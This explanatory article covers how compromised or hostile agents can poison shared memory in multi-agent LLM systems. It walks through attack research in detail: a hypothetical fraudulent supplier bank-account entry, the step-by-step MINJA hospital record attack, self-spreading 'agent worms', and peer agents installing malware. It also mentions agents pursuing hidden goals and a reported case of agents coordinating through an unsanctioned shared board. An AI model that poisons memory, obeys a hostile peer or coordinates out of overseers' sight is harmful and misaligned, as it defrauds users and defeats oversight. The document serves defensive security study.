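# Compromised agents with legitimate write access to shared memory in multi-agent AI systems

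## How AI agents share memory and what an insider is

Multi-agent AI systems are groups of programs, each running on a large language model, that divide a task among themselves. Many of these systems keep a shared memory, a persistent store that several agents read from and write to and whose contents enter their prompts in later tasks. The store saves work, but it also gives every agent a way to influence the others. An agent with a hidden or hostile goal can use its legitimate write access to store something false, and another agent can act on it weeks later. Security researchers call an agent with such a goal an insider. They disagree about whether designers of shared memory should assume an insider from the start or worry first about hostile text from outside.

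### Agents and why they keep a memory

A language model on its own takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model combined with reasoning, planning, perception, memory and the use of tools such as search engines, databases and code interpreters. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop. It gives the model the task, the latest observation and anything it has fetched from memory, carries out the action the model writes, and feeds back the result. An action can be a web search, a payment, a message to another agent or an edit to a shared store.

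Nothing in this loop changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so an agent without a memory begins each task with no trace of the last one. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls this the episodic design and explains that it is convenient for safety because a designer who has checked the current prompt and tool calls has checked everything that matters. Persistent memory removes that convenience, but it lets agents avoid repeating work, keep to a user's preferences and improve with experience without retraining. Research has focused more on the benefits of memory than on its drawbacks. In the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, accumulating and retrieving stored state gets more attention than governing or repairing it.

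Shared memory also lets an agent pass on a fact without knowing in advance who will need it, as a direct message would require. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that updates a billing record. The change affects a planning agent's schedule, an analytics dashboard and a compliance audit trail. The support agent writes the change to shared memory once, and any agent that needs it can look it up, perhaps days later. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the memory service they tested.

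### The path of an entry

An entry is a stored piece of text with metadata. Margalit and colleagues write it as $w_i = (a_i, c_i, s_i, t_i, p_i)$, where $a_i$ is the writing agent, $c_i$ the content, $s_i$ the scope (who may see it), $t_i$ the time and $p_i$ the provenance. Provenance is the record of who or what produced the entry and which earlier entries it derives from.

The path begins at the write interface, the designed route by which an agent's output becomes an entry. Sometimes the agent makes a direct call to the store. Often the system saves contributions automatically. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, studied memory in single agents and found four channels for a write:

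- an explicit instruction to remember something;
- a standing policy in the agent's setup text, for instance to save anything relevant;
- compaction, in which the model summarises a long history when the context window fills up or the session ends;
- the conversion of a completed task into a reusable procedure.

In the first channel, an instruction determines the exact words stored. In the other three, the model itself chooses what to store, and the systems described typically save its choice without checking it.

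Once inside, an entry may sit unchanged, or the system may merge it with similar ones, resolve conflicts or discard it as useless. Retrieval comes next. When an agent starts a task, software searches the store and copies the relevant entries into the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the result for agent $i$ as

$$\text{context}_i(t) = R(M_i, q_i) \cup R(M_{\text{shared}}, q_i),$$

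where $q_i$ is the agent's current query, $M_i$ its private store, $M_{\text{shared}}$ the common one and $R$ the search. The agent need not ask for any of this. In the system that Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, built, a central layer picks up to ten entries above a relevance threshold, rewrites them as plain sentences and places them ahead of the user's question.

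An entry in a private store reaches other agents only after it is promoted, meaning moved into shared memory. Some systems decide whether to share an entry when it is written. For example, *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes Collaborative Memory, which writes generally useful information to the shared layer and user-specific information to the private one. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats promotion as separate from access control: permissions determine who can write, but someone must still decide which candidate entries should shape the whole team's behaviour.

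Then another agent reuses the entry. In *MAPLE-Guard*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) model each step of the path as a link with a source, a target, an item, an operation and a time. They observe that a chain of these links need not follow the channels agents use to exchange messages. For example, one agent writes an entry, the system promotes it, and a second agent retrieves it in a later round, though the two agents have never communicated. A monitor that watches only messages would miss this connection.

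### The main forms of shared memory

*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) lists several ways to lay out agent memory: a private store for each agent, a central store for all, and hybrids. In practice, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), multi-agent frameworks tend to either share everything or isolate every agent. Read and write permissions vary widely among the designs that share memory.

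The oldest design for sharing memory is the blackboard, a common message board from the AI systems of the 1970s and 1980s, where specialist programs post partial results for others to build on. Han and Zhang (2025) revived it for language models in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*. Every agent can read and write the public part of their board. In each round, a control unit selects some agents, and each one takes the entire board as its prompt and posts its output back to the board. Agents in a dispute can move to a private space, and a "cleaner" agent removes messages it judges useless or redundant. Because agents read the whole board instead of searching it, a false message reaches every agent selected after it is posted, until the cleaner deletes it. Han and Zhang's board serves one question over at most four rounds, but it becomes a shared memory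 in the full sense when designers keep it between tasks. In *Terrarium*, a testbed for attacks on agent teams, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2025) count event logs, shared documents and searchable memories among the blackboard's modern descendants.

A blackboard system can also give agents narrower access rights. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a main agent posts requests that all helper agents read. To stop helpers from influencing one another, the designers had them write their answers on a separate board that only the main agent can see. A hostile helper could still mislead the main agent, but it would have no direct route to the other helpers.

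Most current systems use a vector store. Software converts each entry into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with each query. It then returns the $k$ entries whose embeddings are closest to the query's, usually by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two such lists. *SMSR* (2026) stresses that, unlike a fixed set of company documents, this store keeps growing as the agents themselves add to it, typically with every interaction, so the same write path that makes the memory useful can be used to poison it. An entry can reach any agent that has permission to read it and asks something similar. The group of writers can also be large. *MemPoison* (2026) considers workplace assistants that extract facts from a shared chat channel, where any member's messages can influence the answers that other people get later. Lum and Zhang's design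 limits writing to two agents, one that records the user's stable preferences and one that records the current task, while a third agent only receives.

Some teams store records of past successful tasks. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) describes a basic setup in which three agents debate a question, and the system saves the record of their collaboration if they solve it. Before a later debate, all three agents receive the three most similar records. Ahn and Chang also tested G-Memory, a more elaborate system that organises past records in a hierarchy and retrieves them more selectively. In this form of shared memory, agents write by taking part in the task, without calling a write function. The saved record includes remarks that had no bearing on the answer, along with the reasoning that did.

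Shared files come closest to ordinary office practice. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a workspace that stores task specifications, tool settings, generated code and a version history, but not the conversations that produced them. Owners control everything, stewards can edit, and viewers can load and query the workspace but can add their own data only to a copy. Teams can also share skill files, which are written procedures that an agent loads and follows. Dash and colleagues rate skill files a higher-impact target than stored facts because they directly control what the agent does.

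### Why stored text can steer a model

Retrieved memory entries go into the same prompt as the agent's instructions. Conventional software can keep commands and data separate, but a language model receives one sequence of text. Dash and colleagues identify this missing boundary as a basic weakness of agent memory. They also point out a second weakness, that a model cannot reliably tell which source a passage in a mixed prompt came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking and found that they rely more on how a text sounds than on its marked role, which limits how much labels help. The degree of confusion, measured before the model produced any output, predicted whether an attack would succeed.

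Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker places text in material that the model should treat as data, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as an instruction. The hostile text must be in the prompt each time for the attack to work. A poisoned memory entry, written to mislead whichever agent retrieves it later, needs to be written successfully only once, because the system then delivers it to agents as part of its normal operation. The entry can contain a false fact instead of an instruction, provided that the retrieving agent's task leads it to act on that fact.

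Stored text also tends to lose the record of who wrote it. Margalit and colleagues call it "provenance collapse" when an agent retrieves a fact without its original writer, source system or timestamp. Even a system that keeps this information may not show it to the model. In the one Xiong and colleagues built, the memory manager holds the full provenance chain, but the model receives at most a few fields about origin. Lum and Zhang's system inserts entries as a system message, the part of the prompt where developers normally put their own instructions, so an unverified note from another agent gets the same privileged position.

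### A false bank account

In a hypothetical example, a company runs three agents that share one vector store. The researcher looks up suppliers and records their details, the buyer places orders and pays invoices, and the reviewer checks each payment before it goes out.

An attacker has compromised the researcher. When asked to compare prices for laboratory glassware, the researcher does so correctly, but it also writes a note saying that one supplier has changed banks and listing an account number that the attacker controls. The write interface accepts the note because recording supplier details is part of the researcher's job. The note first goes into the researcher's private memory, and the system then promotes it to the shared store because payment details are useful to other agents.

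Three weeks later a genuine invoice arrives. The buyer's software searches the store for the supplier, finds the false entry among the closest matches and copies it into the prompt, next to the invoice and the standing instruction to pay on time. The invoice shows the old account, but the entry seems to explain the difference, so the buyer prepares a payment to the new account. The reviewer searches the same store, retrieves the same entry and approves the payment. The buyer pays, then logs the payment, which adds a second entry containing the false number, this time under the buyer's name.

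The harm in the supplier case came from the entry's authority, meaning what it is allowed to cause. A note fit to inform a price comparison ended up redirecting a payment. Nobody stole a password or changed a permission, and the researcher never sent the buyer a message. Rules about who may read what would not have helped either. Lum and Zhang acknowledge this limit in their own design, which controls which entries are visible but does not stop a malicious writer from corrupting what the reading agent believes about a user.

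### Insiders and outside attackers

A compromised agent, or insider, is a legitimate member of the system that pursues a hidden or hostile goal using only the access it was granted. Studies define the limits of that access differently. Ahn and Chang's insider can only contribute to discussions; it cannot call a write function, edit records, control the search or touch another agent's prompt. Xiong and colleagues' attacker controls one or a few harmless-looking agents and can also write entries directly to any store within its reach, but not to other agents' private stores.

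An outside attacker is not a member of the system and can only supply content that the agents may read. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who cannot see or edit the memory, change the agent's setup text, pose as the user or observe the agent's reasoning, and so works through web pages, documents, emails and tool outputs. They exclude stores shared by several users, which they treat as a case with a stronger attacker.

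The researcher in the supplier case could have become an insider in several ways:

- It read a web page or email with injected instructions, and these took over its behaviour. An outside attacker has then acquired an insider.
- Its operator is hostile. A contractor might run the agent on the company's behalf and want the money, or a thief might have taken over a member's account.
- Someone tampered with its weights, so that the model misbehaves under chosen conditions, or with a tool whose results it relies on.
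- The model pursues a goal of its own that its developers did not intend, with no attacker involved. Nakamura and colleagues list such misalignment beside malicious agents and data poisoning.

Any of these can stay hidden for a while. According to *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), the hardest to detect is an agent that behaves well for a long period, earns trust and only then starts writing falsehoods.

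An honest researcher that copies the false account number from a forged supplier page is a borderline case. *SuperLocalMemory* classes this as indirect injection, separate from a malicious agent's own writes, but in both cases the shared store ends up with the same sentence under the same writer's name. Afterwards, an honest researcher will correct the entry if it comes across the real account number, and the forger depends on some agent visiting the page again. A compromised researcher can write a second entry to support the first and answer the reviewer's questions.

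## The case for assuming that a fellow agent is compromised

In the supplier case, the researcher's note passed every check the company had. The system could confirm that the request came from the researcher, that the researcher had permission to record supplier details, and that the note had the usual form, but it had no way to confirm that the supplier had changed banks. Access control, the part of a system that decides who may do what, does not check whether an entry is true, so a hostile member with write permission can add false entries through the normal interface without bypassing anything.

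The insider view assumes that some agent on the team may be lying, because a designer cannot rule out every way an agent might turn hostile. Whatever the cause, a hostile agent's entries reach shared memory through the same interface and with the same permissions. Filtering web pages and emails guards only against injected text. A designer who takes the insider view has to protect the readers of shared memory from false entries, regardless of why the agent wrote them.

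Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, observe that many existing multi-agent frameworks assume every agent shares the task's objective. This assumption is hard to check. Nakamura and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue a hidden second goal through actions that look valid, and that the number of possible hidden goals is large.

Memory makes the problem worse. A model does not reliably separate data from instructions, so permission to store information is also permission to influence behaviour. *SMSR* points out that access controls built on that separation therefore do not carry over to agent memory. The company would never have let the researcher order a payment, but the researcher caused one by writing a sentence to memory, which it was allowed to do.

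Time also favours the attacker. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) offers a simple model in which each of $N(t)$ occasions up to time $t$ carries the same independent chance $p_w$ of leaving a poisoned entry in memory, and nobody detects or deletes anything. The probability of at least one poisoned entry is then

$$1-(1-p_w)^{N(t)}.$$

With a one-in-a-thousand chance on each occasion, the probability of at least one compromise reaches 63% after a thousand occasions and exceeds 99.9% after ten thousand. A shared store reaches these levels sooner than a private one because every member's occasions count toward the total. The model does not estimate real risk, since provenance checks, filters and deletion all lower the result, but it shows why "none of our agents has been compromised so far" is weak support for a store meant to last for years.

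### An insider's write compared with an external exploit

Suppose a thief had put the same false account number into the shared memory by exploiting a bug in the database software. The buyer would have retrieved the same sentence and paid the same amount. But the two attacks differ in how they begin, what powers they use, what traces they leave, and how the company can prevent a repeat and clean up.

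The thief has to find a flaw before doing anything else, while the researcher can simply write.

An exploit can also give an attacker powers that nobody granted, such as editing other agents' entries or signing an entry with another agent's name. A compromised researcher agent has only its own permissions, so it cannot rewrite the buyer agent's notes. It can still cause damage beyond those permissions, because the buyer can pay, the reviewer can approve, and both read what the researcher writes.

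The researcher's note appears in the log as an ordinary line, without the kind of anomaly a break-in often leaves, such as a malformed request or an entry that matches no task. The line names the researcher, but that helps only once somebody suspects the entry. Suspicion can come late because, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes, a malicious write does no harm until a later session retrieves it. Even then, an investigator would start with the buyer, the agent that sent the money.

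The company can patch a software bug once it knows about it, but it cannot patch the researcher agent's permission, because the permission works as intended. It can withdraw the permission, but then nobody records supplier details. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, measured this trade-off in one agent framework, using hostile text that spreads between agents through their files and messages. Disabling messaging stopped the text from spreading but left it in the agent's files, while disabling file writing stopped it from persisting but still let it spread. Only disabling both prevented persistence and spread, and this also prevented the agent's legitimate work. They conclude that permissions of this kind cannot distinguish a legitimate use of a capability from one that an attacker has induced. The company could still replace the researcher agent with a clean one, if it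 knows which agent is compromised.

Cleanup after a break-in can be as simple as restoring the previous day's backup. But an insider's false entries are mixed in with months of true ones under the same name, and honest agents may have built on them, as the buyer did when it logged the payment. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* points out that stored text has an advantage over a model's weights, because people can inspect, filter or delete an entry without retraining anything. Even so, finding everything that came from the researcher's note takes much longer than deleting the note.

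Real incidents can combine the two kinds of attack. Someone who steals a member's login details breaks in from outside and then writes as an insider, so the company has to close the security hole and also sort through plausible entries.

### The unequal powers of insiders

"Legitimate write access" covers both Xiong and colleagues' attacker, which writes entries itself, and Ahn and Chang's, which can only talk. In *SAFE-Mem* (2026), the attacker may be another principal (a user, agent or service whose identity the system recognises and ties to permissions) that shares the memory but cannot write to the store directly. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) assumes an outsider who takes no part in any task but can add text to the documents that an agent searches.

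| Study | Attacker | How its text reaches other agents | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | One or a few member agents | Writes entries directly to any store within its reach | Write to other agents' private stores |
| Nakamura and colleagues | One member of a scheduling team | Changes messages on its own blackboard and states its preferences | Reach other blackboards |
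| Ahn and Chang | One of three debating agents | Speaks in the debate, which the system saves if the team succeeds | Call a write function, edit records or control the search |
| *MemPoison* | A member of a shared chat channel, or someone using a member's account | Talks in the channel, from which an agent extracts facts | Decide alone what the agent extracts |
| *SAFE-Mem* | Another principal, or the author of a document | Talks to the agent or supplies material, from which the agent writes entries | Write directly or forge the record of where text came from |
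| Sun and colleagues | One or more members of a discussion | Sends messages and declares decisions during the discussion | Change other agents' prompts, memories or outputs |
| Lupinacci and colleagues | An outsider | Plants text in a searchable document | See the model's weights or the search method |
| Zha and Wang | An outsider | Posts text where agents will read it | Open the agents' files or change their software |

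These differences determine which defences apply. A limit on how many entries each agent may write would restrain Xiong and colleagues' attacker. It would not restrain Ahn and Chang's attacker, which never calls the write interface and had at most three earlier debates in which to plant its text. If the researcher in the supplier case had only been able to speak in meetings, its remark about the new bank account would have lasted only if the minutes recorded it. But the remark would then have had the authority of a team record instead of one agent's note.

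An attacker can get text stored just by talking to an agent. *SMSR* cites an injection success rate of about 98% for MINJA, an earlier attack that plants records without direct access to memory, in shared settings with GPT-4 and Claude models. That figure measures only whether records enter the store, which is the start of an attack, and it can't be used to estimate the success of attackers with other powers. The same caution applies throughout this literature. For example, a designer whose system has another program summarise everything first can learn little from a result for an agent that picks its own words.

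### Whether agents obey their peers

An insider gains most when the other agents do what it asks. Lupinacci and colleagues tested whether 18 models that were current in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models, would install malware on the computers they controlled. In the direct version, a user typed the harmful request. In the document version, the agent found the request hidden in a document while answering an innocent question. In the peer version, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, which had access to the computer's terminal.

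Seventeen of the 18 models (94.4%) installed the malware at least once when the user asked, 15 (83.3%) did so because of the document, and all 18 did so when a peer asked. Fifteen models therefore failed every version, and the evidence that agents do for a peer what they otherwise refuse comes from the other three. Llama 4 refused both the user and the document, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused only the document.

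Lupinacci and colleagues tried six versions of the request up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. Such strict scoring could make occasional lapses look like consistent compliance. But one version worked on every model in the peer test, which suggests that the scoring did not have that effect there. In the document test, the most effective version worked on about 78% of the models.

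A bigger difficulty is that the second agent's only role was to carry out instructions from the first, so its obedience was partly what the designers had asked for. It also received the command without the insistent language that surrounded it in the document. That language may have made the more careful models less likely to comply. Lupinacci and colleagues interpret the result as implicit trust between agents. The experiment cannot fully separate that trust from the assigned role, though designers who build teams of specialists will often assign such roles.

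The harm a trusted peer could cause also depended heavily on the tools available to the agent that obeyed it. In a follow-up with three of the models, Lupinacci and colleagues gave the agents only a tool for checking network connections. The peer attack failed on all three because the second agent picked out the network address it needed and ignored the rest, though harmful requests from a user or a document still succeeded. When the tool was a file-search program that can also launch other commands, the peer attack worked again on all three models.

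The percentages are for models available in mid-2025, and developers have since released several newer generations. The experiment also used live messages. In a shared memory, the second agent would find the request or the false fact among its retrieved entries, possibly without knowing that a peer wrote it. The experiment did not test whether the agent would then be more or less willing to act on it.

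### How one compromised agent affects others

In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) assume that an attacker already controls one agent and examine how far the harm can spread in three open-source frameworks where a main agent creates subagents to handle parts of a task. In OpenClaw, a widely used framework for personal agents, a subagent that holds an ongoing conversation starts with a copy of its parent's full context, including the chat history. Any hostile instruction in the parent's memory is copied too, so when every new agent receives a full copy, one injection into the main agent reaches all of its descendants.

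Cai and colleagues used a harmless instruction in their demonstration. They told the main agent to read out a file whenever a user typed a keyword, then had it create a subagent whose only task was to tell jokes about history. Nobody told the subagent about the file. When a user typed the keyword, the subagent still read out the file, including text that Cai and colleagues had added after the main agent created the subagent.

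A copy can also outlast the original. If agent $a$ creates agent $b$ at time $t_0$, then $b$ starts with a snapshot,

$$m(b) = m(a)|_{t_0},$$

where $m$ stands for an agent's memory. Removing the hostile text from $a$ later does not remove it from $b$. In the supplier case, the company might delete the false account number from the shared store while a subagent created the week before, to work through a backlog of invoices, still held the old entry.

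Inherited context is a private copy, not shared memory, but another of their demonstrations involved a shared file. The main agent read the file, judged it safe and recorded that verdict in a second file. Meanwhile, a compromised subagent overwrote the first file. The verdict stayed in place, and the framework did not notify either agent of what the other had done. Any later agent that relied on the verdict would have trusted unchecked content.

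Cai and colleagues reproduced these weaknesses with models from five other vendors and attribute the weaknesses to the framework. The other two frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes, give a subagent only a short description of its role, so hostile text spreads only if the parent includes it. Cai and colleagues consider this protection mostly a side effect of having fewer features. The study shows what can happen when the agents had command-line access, but it does not measure how often a compromise would spread.

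Hostile text can also spread between agents that did not create one another. Zha and Wang built a text version of a computer worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. It can spread without a software flaw. An agent reads a hostile message in a shared channel and writes a version of it into a file, such as its list of scheduled tasks. When the agent reads the file at its next scheduled check, the text leads it to post a message that another agent reads and stores in turn.

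In each of three open-source frameworks, an infection that began with a single message spread to three agents with no further human action. An infection that crossed from one framework to another also reached three agents. Zha and Wang then let an infected agent with few permissions send instructions to an agent that could run code, and the second agent carried them out with its own permissions. The researcher agent likewise got the buyer agent to act with the buyer's permissions, but it did so through an entry in shared memory rather than a message.

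Zha and Wang write the underlying pattern as

$$W^{\tau}(f) \prec R^{\uparrow}(f) \prec A^{H},$$

meaning that someone writes tainted text to a file $f$, an agent later reads it into its prompt, and the agent then takes a high-risk action. They consider the reading more dangerous than the writing, since a poisoned file does nothing until an agent with the power to act reads it. This complicates the insider view a little. It suggests that controlling who may write matters less than controlling what an agent may do after it has read.

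Models also complied more often when the framework loaded a file into the user's part of the prompt than into the system message. Zha and Wang suggest that models treat the user's part as a direct command, and that text just before the response influences them more. Of the 31 files and similar stores they identified as possible carriers, 26 fed into the user's part.

The evidence is weaker than the word "worm" suggests. Zha and Wang report complete compliance for only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both small and now old. Most of their other results record only whether an attack succeeded. They also withheld the frameworks' names and the attack texts while the maintainers worked on fixes, which is responsible but prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

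### A malicious member with little effect

The experiments with Nakamura and colleagues' testbed, Terrarium, are less alarming. Ten agents running on GPT-4.1-mini scheduled meetings through shared blackboards, and a normalised score measured how well the result met everyone's preferences. One malicious agent reduced the average score from 81.8 to 81.7, while scores varied by about 9 points either way. Nakamura and colleagues say in their discussion of the results that the reduction is not significant, which fits these scores better than their statement elsewhere that a single adversarial agent is enough to misalign the whole system.

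An outside adversary who could tamper with any agent's messages did slightly more damage than the insider. After three rounds of tampering, the score fell to 79.1, well within the normal variation. The outsider had broader powers than the insider, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is more dangerous in general.

Other attacks in the same testbed worked every time. In one, an agent asked a second agent for private information that the second had received from a third. The second agent answered accurately, despite instructions to keep such information secret. In another, the attacker overloaded the agents' context windows until the run failed, at a fraction of what the task cost. On this evidence, a malicious member is better at stealing information and stopping work than at steering a team towards a bad decision.

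However, false entries may be more dangerous in other tasks than in scheduling. A schedule combines the preferences of ten agents, and each agent knows its own, so one lying agent has limited influence. In the supplier case, by contrast, the payment depended on a single fact that only the researcher had looked up.

### Harm without an outside attacker

In much of this evidence, the attack starts with an outsider. Lupinacci and colleagues started with a poisoned document, Zha and Wang started with a hostile message, and Cai and colleagues assume that attackers usually take over the first agent by injecting text. These studies show what a compromised agent can do to its peers, but not that agents often turn hostile on their own.

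Agents can lead one another astray without an outsider's help. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry in which the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned shared board to coordinate during the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Screening outside content for hostile instructions would not have caught the agents' messages to one another.

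## The case for starting from hostile outside content

Most people who want to misuse a company's AI agents have no account on its systems and no agent on the team. They can send an email, publish a web page or release a software package, and wait for an agent to read it. A study that gives its attacker write access therefore leaves out a hard part of the attack. Researchers who start from outside content assume an honest agent misled by hostile text, and they would put the main defence at the point where such text enters memory. A good defence there would also stop some agents from becoming hostile insiders, since injected text is one way that happens.

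### How much access the attacker needs

Early work on poisoned memory assumed a powerful attacker. The 2024 attack AgentPoison, for example, works only if the attacker can insert or change memory entries directly, as *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) points out. Torres, Shrestha and Misra call this requirement impractical in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026). They also consider it impractical for an attacker to talk to the agent, because the attacker would need the user's login details.

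Their attacker can only send emails and calendar invitations to an office assistant that reads its user's inbox. They assume the assistant's software is sound, nobody can tamper with its memory and the user's account is secure. Their "internal" adversaries are colleagues, contractors and business partners who don't control any agent but know enough about current projects to write a convincing email.

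An attack like the one in the supplier case doesn't require a compromised researcher. In one scenario, an attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

Torres and colleagues tried 16 scenarios on five memory designs, running each design with four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek's V4-Flash. Before each attack, the memory held emails and meetings from a simulated working week. The assistants stored about 98% of the hostile messages, and poisoned entries then changed their behaviour at an average rate of about 60%. The most resistant design, ExpeL, keeps past action plans as examples instead of facts, and its rate ranged from 28% to 63% depending on the model.

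The 98% figure is good evidence for starting from hostile outside content. Someone who could only send email got false text into memory almost as reliably as a member with write access would have. But these assistants saved nearly everything they read, and it is harder to get false text into the memory of more selective agents this way.

### How outside text becomes an entry

Dash and colleagues sorted attacks by how they get an agent to save something. They ran 3,240 test cases across six classes of attack on the personal agents OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. Their "attack success rate" counts entries written to memory, so it measures only the first half of an attack. A second rate is the share of those entries that influenced a later session.

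| Attack class | What the outside text does | OpenClaw: stored / then acted on | Hermes: stored / then acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Tells the agent to remember something | 18% / 44% | 43% / 86% |
| Conditional command | Asks for a write once the user gives a common reply, such as agreement | 68% / 14% | 76% / 93% |
| Repetition | Repeats a claim until the agent's summary keeps it | 45% / 11% | 85% / 70% |
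| Plausible fact | Presents a falsehood as useful knowledge | 8% / 6% | 65% / 42% |
| False precedent | Supplies an invented record of a past success | 32% / 12% | 73% / 35% |
| Poisoned procedure | Adds a hostile step to a task that the agent turns into a reusable skill | Not applicable | 58% / 62% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives a complete-attack rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the systems' designs. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, which helps an agent with long tasks but also makes it easier to poison. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to.

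The supplier's false account number belongs in the "plausible fact" row. OpenClaw stored only 8% of such falsehoods, but an insider that can write directly to the store would not face that obstacle. Write access therefore helps an attacker much more against a cautious agent than against the assistants that Torres and colleagues tested. The rates might differ in real use, because the test put hostile email, web and Slack text in the prompt, labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it.

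### From a stored entry to a harmful action

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed poisoned entries over many tasks. An honest agent worked through a series of office, travel, banking and chat tasks. It started each task with an empty context window, apart from what it retrieved from memory. The attacker added hostile text to a single tool result, usually during the first task. Yang and colleagues built 155 such series and ran them with five memory systems, mainly using GPT-5.6 Luna.

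In the 93 series that stayed within one kind of work, four systems stored at least part of the hostile text about 98% of the time or more. The fifth, Mem0, which extracts short facts, did so 61% of the time. The attacker succeeded in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the system. That range rose to 30% to 71% when a second model had improved the hostile text through repeated trials.

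Storage alone was a poor predictor of the outcome. The Graphiti system stored the original text in almost every run but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks, because its search returns short statements about how things are related and can leave out the record that contains the attack. Poison also spread within memory as agents acted on it and saved what they had done. In the A-MEM system, 40% of retrievals containing poison included such later copies, and the improved text raised this to 63%.

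The attack was weaker when the memory already held harmless material. In 31 of the series, the agent began with about 50 earlier conversations in memory. The attacker succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with the memory system Letta. But with another system, Memora, 45% of runs included at least one harmful action, because an average run gave the attacker more than 20 chances.

The same question hangs over MINJA, the attack whose high injection rate *SMSR* cites. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, assume that the attacker is an ordinary user and that all users share one memory. The agent saves each question with the reasoning it used to answer it, and later retrieves similar records as worked examples. In a hospital, the attack works as follows:

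1. The attacker asks about one patient and adds a false explanation that this patient's data is now filed under another patient's number.
2. The agent repeats the explanation in its reasoning, looks up the wrong patient and saves the whole record.
3. The attacker asks similar questions with less and less of the explanation. The saved examples lead the agent to supply the missing part itself, until a plain question produces the false reasoning.
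4. A doctor later asks a genuine question about the first patient. The agent retrieves the false records, because their questions now look ordinary, and returns the second patient's data.

In Dong and colleagues' tests on agents for medical records, online shopping and exam questions, 98.2% of the attack queries produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later test questions got the attacker's answer. When they raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, attack success on one set of medical records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% on a second medical set and in the shopping task.

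In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue that such results depend on idealised conditions. With GPT-4o-mini, their version of MINJA succeeded 62% of the time when the memory was empty, but less than 7% of the time when it already held six genuine entries. After they doubled the number of attack queries and had the agent retrieve ten records instead of three, success rose to 38%.

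Sunil and colleagues ran a small test, with one pair of patients and at most four attack queries, where Dong and colleagues had used 15 on the medical records. It also searched memory by counting the character changes between two questions, while Dong and colleagues mostly compared meanings. Two of the six genuine entries in Sunil and colleagues' test concerned the targeted patient, but none of the 50 harmless queries that Dong and colleagues mixed into their main medical tests were about the target. Correct entries on the same subject may therefore protect an agent better than a large but unrelated memory. A supplier whose bank details appear in just one older entry would have little of this protection.

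MINJA also shows that the complaint about unrealistic access doesn't apply to every system. Torres and colleagues are right that an attacker would need stolen login details to talk to someone else's personal assistant, but when all users share a memory, the attacker needs only their own account.

### Guarding the point of entry

If most hostile entries begin as outside text, screening that text with existing prompt-injection defences could block some of them. Dash and colleagues tested four such defences. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to check the text. It caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. Its detection rate was 84% for attacks with visible signs, such as commands or heavy repetition, but only 42.5% for those that resembled normal content. Another defence, DataFilter, caught 23% of the attacks and flagged more than half of the harmless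 inputs. Adapting three of the defences to memory attacks modestly improved two of them and made PromptArmor slightly worse.

Torres and colleagues found the same weakness in a more severe form. PromptArmor, this time with a ChatGPT model, caught 85% of emails that gave blunt orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. DataFilter caught no emails of either kind.

They therefore built a defence, AM-Sentry, in which a language model scores each candidate entry before the system saves it. An optional second screen checks entries when the system retrieves them. The strictest version admitted 15% of the polite attacks on average with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the detailed checklist. With the second screen, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with the three stronger models and 20% with Llama.

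In the memory design that Torres and colleagues report in most detail, the stricter settings made the assistant slightly less useful. Its answers typically lost 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale of overlap with reference answers. The weakest model lost more because it rejected many genuine entries. Torres and colleagues consider the tradeoff acceptable, but they tested it on one invented working week, chose the scoring weights by intuition and did not test an attacker who knew about the defence.

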